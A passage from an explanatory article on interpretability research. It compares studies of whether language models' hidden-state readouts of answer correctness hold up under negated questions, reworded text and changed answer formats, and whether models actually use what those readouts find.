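| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 0.757 | 0.351 | 0.733 | 0.767 |

Qwen2.5 14B's verdicts separated right from wrong answers almost as well under the negated question as under the ordinary one. The original readout reversed because the hidden state now contained the word "no" for right answers, which is the correct reply to the negated question. In Qwen2.5 7B, the verdicts themselves reversed, although the hidden states still separated right from wrong answers as well as before. The smaller model's assessment therefore stayed the same, but its verdicts expressed it wrongly.

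Discarding whatever changes between instructions is bound to leave something constant, but this alone would not make the remainder useful for telling right answers from wrong ones under an instruction the method had not seen. Removing random directions made no difference, and removing the directions along which the states varied most overall made the readout worse. Jang and colleagues also estimated E using only pairs of instructions under which the model had expressed the same judgement. The median AUC for the negated correctness question was still 0.784, compared with 0.805 for the full method and 0.694 for the original readout. The method can therefore find useful directions to remove without cases where the model's expressed judgement changed.

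### Late disruption

The disruption appears late in the network. Jang and colleagues fitted a separate readout at each of five depths on the ordinary correctness question, then applied each readout to the other instructions.

| Depth in the network | Ordinary question | "No" means correct | Negated question | Negated question, cleaned readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.699 | 0.700 | 0.699 | 0.702 |
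| Half | 0.786 | 0.781 | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| Three quarters | 0.818 | 0.756 | 0.756 | 0.818 |
| Nine tenths | 0.813 | 0.648 | 0.632 | 0.811 |
| Final layer | 0.815 | 0.640 | 0.650 | 0.802 |

Halfway through, the readout does about equally well under all three instructions. After that, it improves slightly and levels off for the ordinary question but gets worse for the other two. Only changes in what an answer means have this effect. When the answer format changed from yes/no to letters or full sentences, the readout's AUC was on average less than 0.01 below that of a readout fitted on the new format.

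Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found a similar sequence in multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. The position of the winning option was readable as soon as the model had processed the last option, but its letter became readable only near the answer. When they shuffled the letters and left the options in place, a readout trained on the original prompts still found the winning position at the early point, but not the new letter. The models apparently chose an option first and attached the letter afterwards, so an error could occur between the two steps.

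### When the wording of the case changes

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested how well the internal states of ten models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, separated true from false statements after changing the wording. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences in the style of Yoda from Star Wars, and translated the statements into French and Spanish.

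They measured how unfamiliar each altered statement was by its perplexity,

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ ln P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

where N is the number of tokens and P is the probability that the model gave each token uᵢ after reading the ones before it. Perplexity is high when the model finds the text surprising. For Llama 3.1 8B, true and false statements were easy to separate in the original wording of a set of simple facts, with an AUC of at least 0.96. Separation declined as perplexity rose. The decline was about as steep on exam questions the model normally answered correctly, so a right answer on a benchmark did not mean that the internal separation was robust.

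Haller and colleagues trained a new classifier for each altered version, which makes the decline they found harder to attribute to the classifier. A classifier trained on ordinary text may fail on altered text even if the model still represents the difference in another form. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), for example, a fixed direction had an AUC of at least 0.9997 on the original questions but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases. But a fixed readout in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) lost only 7.2% when answers gained openings such as "Simply put".

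However, the decline doesn't prove that the models had lost the information. The classifiers read only the last token of each statement, at a layer the researchers had chosen using the original text, so the information may have moved to another token or layer. Haller and colleagues also conclude that the decline occurs in every model, but for Gemma 3 4B the slope was no larger than its margin of error on any of the four datasets.

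The two studies change different things.

| | Jang and colleagues | Haller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text to be judged | Stays the same | Gains errors, or changes its word order or language |
| Instruction | Asks the opposite question or reverses the answer words | Stays the same where there is one |
| Main readout | Comes from the ordinary question, with shared directions removed | Comes from the altered text |
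| Result | Separation stays almost the same | Separation usually weakens |

Both results can hold, because a model may keep the same assessment when it has to answer in a different way, yet assess unfamiliar text poorly. In the example of the customer's message, Jang and colleagues' change is like reversing what "yes" means, and Haller and colleagues' change is like filling the message with typos.

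The studies agree even where their tests are most similar. Haller and colleagues also negated the statements themselves, so that true ones became false. Their classifiers separated true and false statements as well as before, but the models' own probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" separated them less well. Here too, the internal states held up better than the answers.

Neither study tested a long irrelevant passage before the question. When pseudo-words change a model's verdict, the model may have formed a worse assessment or expressed the same assessment badly, and these results don't show which. The calculation errors that often accompanied those changes suggest that at least some of the assessments were worse.

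### One reply read in two ways

Internal measurements require access to the model's hidden states, which outsiders don't have for closed models. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) instead compared different ways of answering. The researchers put moral questions about up to 105 short stories to eight models in six languages. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-6.1 sol, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3.8-27B.

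For some questions, each reply had to be a sentence that started with "yes" or "no". Huang and colleagues interpreted each reply twice, once by applying a fixed rule to the first word and once by having Claude Sonnet 5 read the whole sentence. The two interpretations differed on 3.3% of replies to plain questions such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and on 31.3% of replies to negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?". Stronger judges checked a sample of the differing cases from negative questions and chose the whole-sentence interpretation at least 93% of the time.

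In many of these replies, the model had expressed its view clearly and the fixed rule had misclassified it. A person who disagrees can answer "Do you not agree?" with "Yes, I do not agree" or "No, I do not agree". The models used both forms, and which one they used varied with the wording and the language. A tester who looks only at the first word could therefore report a flip when neither the assessment nor the stated view had changed.

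Huang and colleagues also changed the word used in a plain question, for example from "wrong" to "right", and converted the answers to a common scale. The result changed substantially in 27% of comparisons when models chose a letter that stood for a full statement, such as "I oppose what Elsa did", and in 8% when they answered in a free sentence. For comparison, three free-sentence replies to the same prompt failed to agree 2.5% of the time.

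Not all of the gap between 27% and 8% comes from models expressing their assessments wrongly. A change counted if the score moved by at least half of the scale, and each label score was an average over two orders of the options, so a changed choice in one order was enough. If each choice had an independent 8% chance of changing, about 15% of the label comparisons would count as changed. Models could also hedge in free sentences, and the analysis left hedged replies out. Models took a clear side in about 85% of free sentences, compared with 99% of label choices, so they had to choose a label for some borderline stories on which they hedged in free sentences.

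A surface cue also affected the answers, as the models favoured the statement that repeated the question's own word in every combination of model and language. All three explanations therefore contribute to the 27%, so these changes should not all be counted as changes in the model's moral values. The greater stability of free-sentence answers shows that the label format itself adds some changes. But a free sentence is also an output, so its stability does not show what the model's internal assessment was.

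### Whether the model uses what a readout finds

A readout can find information that does not influence the verdict. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information about a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the older model BERT and measured how much its predictions suffered. How easily a classifier could read a property did not predict how much removing it hurt the predictions. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), three properties of a sequence of brackets could be read from a small model, but only one affected its performance.

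In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer falsely and tested a readout of truth from its hidden state. They broke the hidden state into thousands of features and removed small groups of them. Removing features important to both the readout and the model's output changed 13% to 27% of the true/false answers. Removing the same number of features important only to the readout changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. Only about 12% of the readout's most important features were among those that most affected the output.

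In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) examined six Pythia models at eight stages of training. A readout could recover the relevant information almost perfectly from the earliest stage, but adding the readout's direction to the hidden state had no clear effect on the answers in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage.

Jang and colleagues have some evidence that their readout is connected to the verdict. They fitted its direction three quarters of the way through the network and added it to the model's internal state there. Switching from a moderate push towards "incorrect" to an equal push towards "correct" raised the share of "correct" verdicts by 9.3 percentage points in the yes/no format, compared with 4.3 points when A meant "correct" and 2.7 points when B did. If the direction carried only the assessment, the format should have mattered less, so part of the effect probably came from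 pushing the model towards the word "yes". The test also used the original direction, before cleaning. Jang and colleagues leave it to future work to show that changing the assessment alone changes the verdict.

Wong and colleagues give a reason for caution here. They copied the signal for the winning option from one prompt into another. This had almost no effect on the answer at the early point, even though the winner was already readable there. It had a strong effect only at the last token before the answer. The early signal may still contribute indirectly, but it does not control the verdict by itself.

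Another limitation is that the readout was fitted with labels, even though the removed directions were not. It could have picked up anything that distinguishes correct from incorrect answers, including signs that a question is hard. Jang and colleagues addressed this by testing the right option against a wrong one for the same question, so difficulty could not separate the two. The cleaned readout still reached an AUC of 0.827 under the negated question, compared with 0.518 for the original.

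They also fitted readouts to the models' own yes/no verdicts instead of the benchmark's answers. When the negated question led a model to contradict its ordinary verdict, the cleaned readout still predicted the ordinary verdict with an AUC of 0.953. This ties the readout more closely to the model's own answers, although those answers still serve as labels for fitting it.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for treating an internal pattern as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. Jang and colleagues' results do well on accuracy and coherence between a question and its negation. They are weaker on uniformity, because most tests used a readout fitted on the same dataset, and weakest on use. "Assessment" is therefore best understood as what a readout can recover, without assuming that the model uses it.

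The method also worked on six other models, but all ten had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and they judged only two-way questions with very short answers. Qwen2.5 14B handled the negated question better than the 7-billion version, so frontier models may express their assessments wrongly less often, though Jev's yes/no flips are a reason not to assume so. Jev's users can't run this test because they see only its probabilities. Laya is open, so researchers could check whether its hidden states still indicate the right definition after a yes/no swap.
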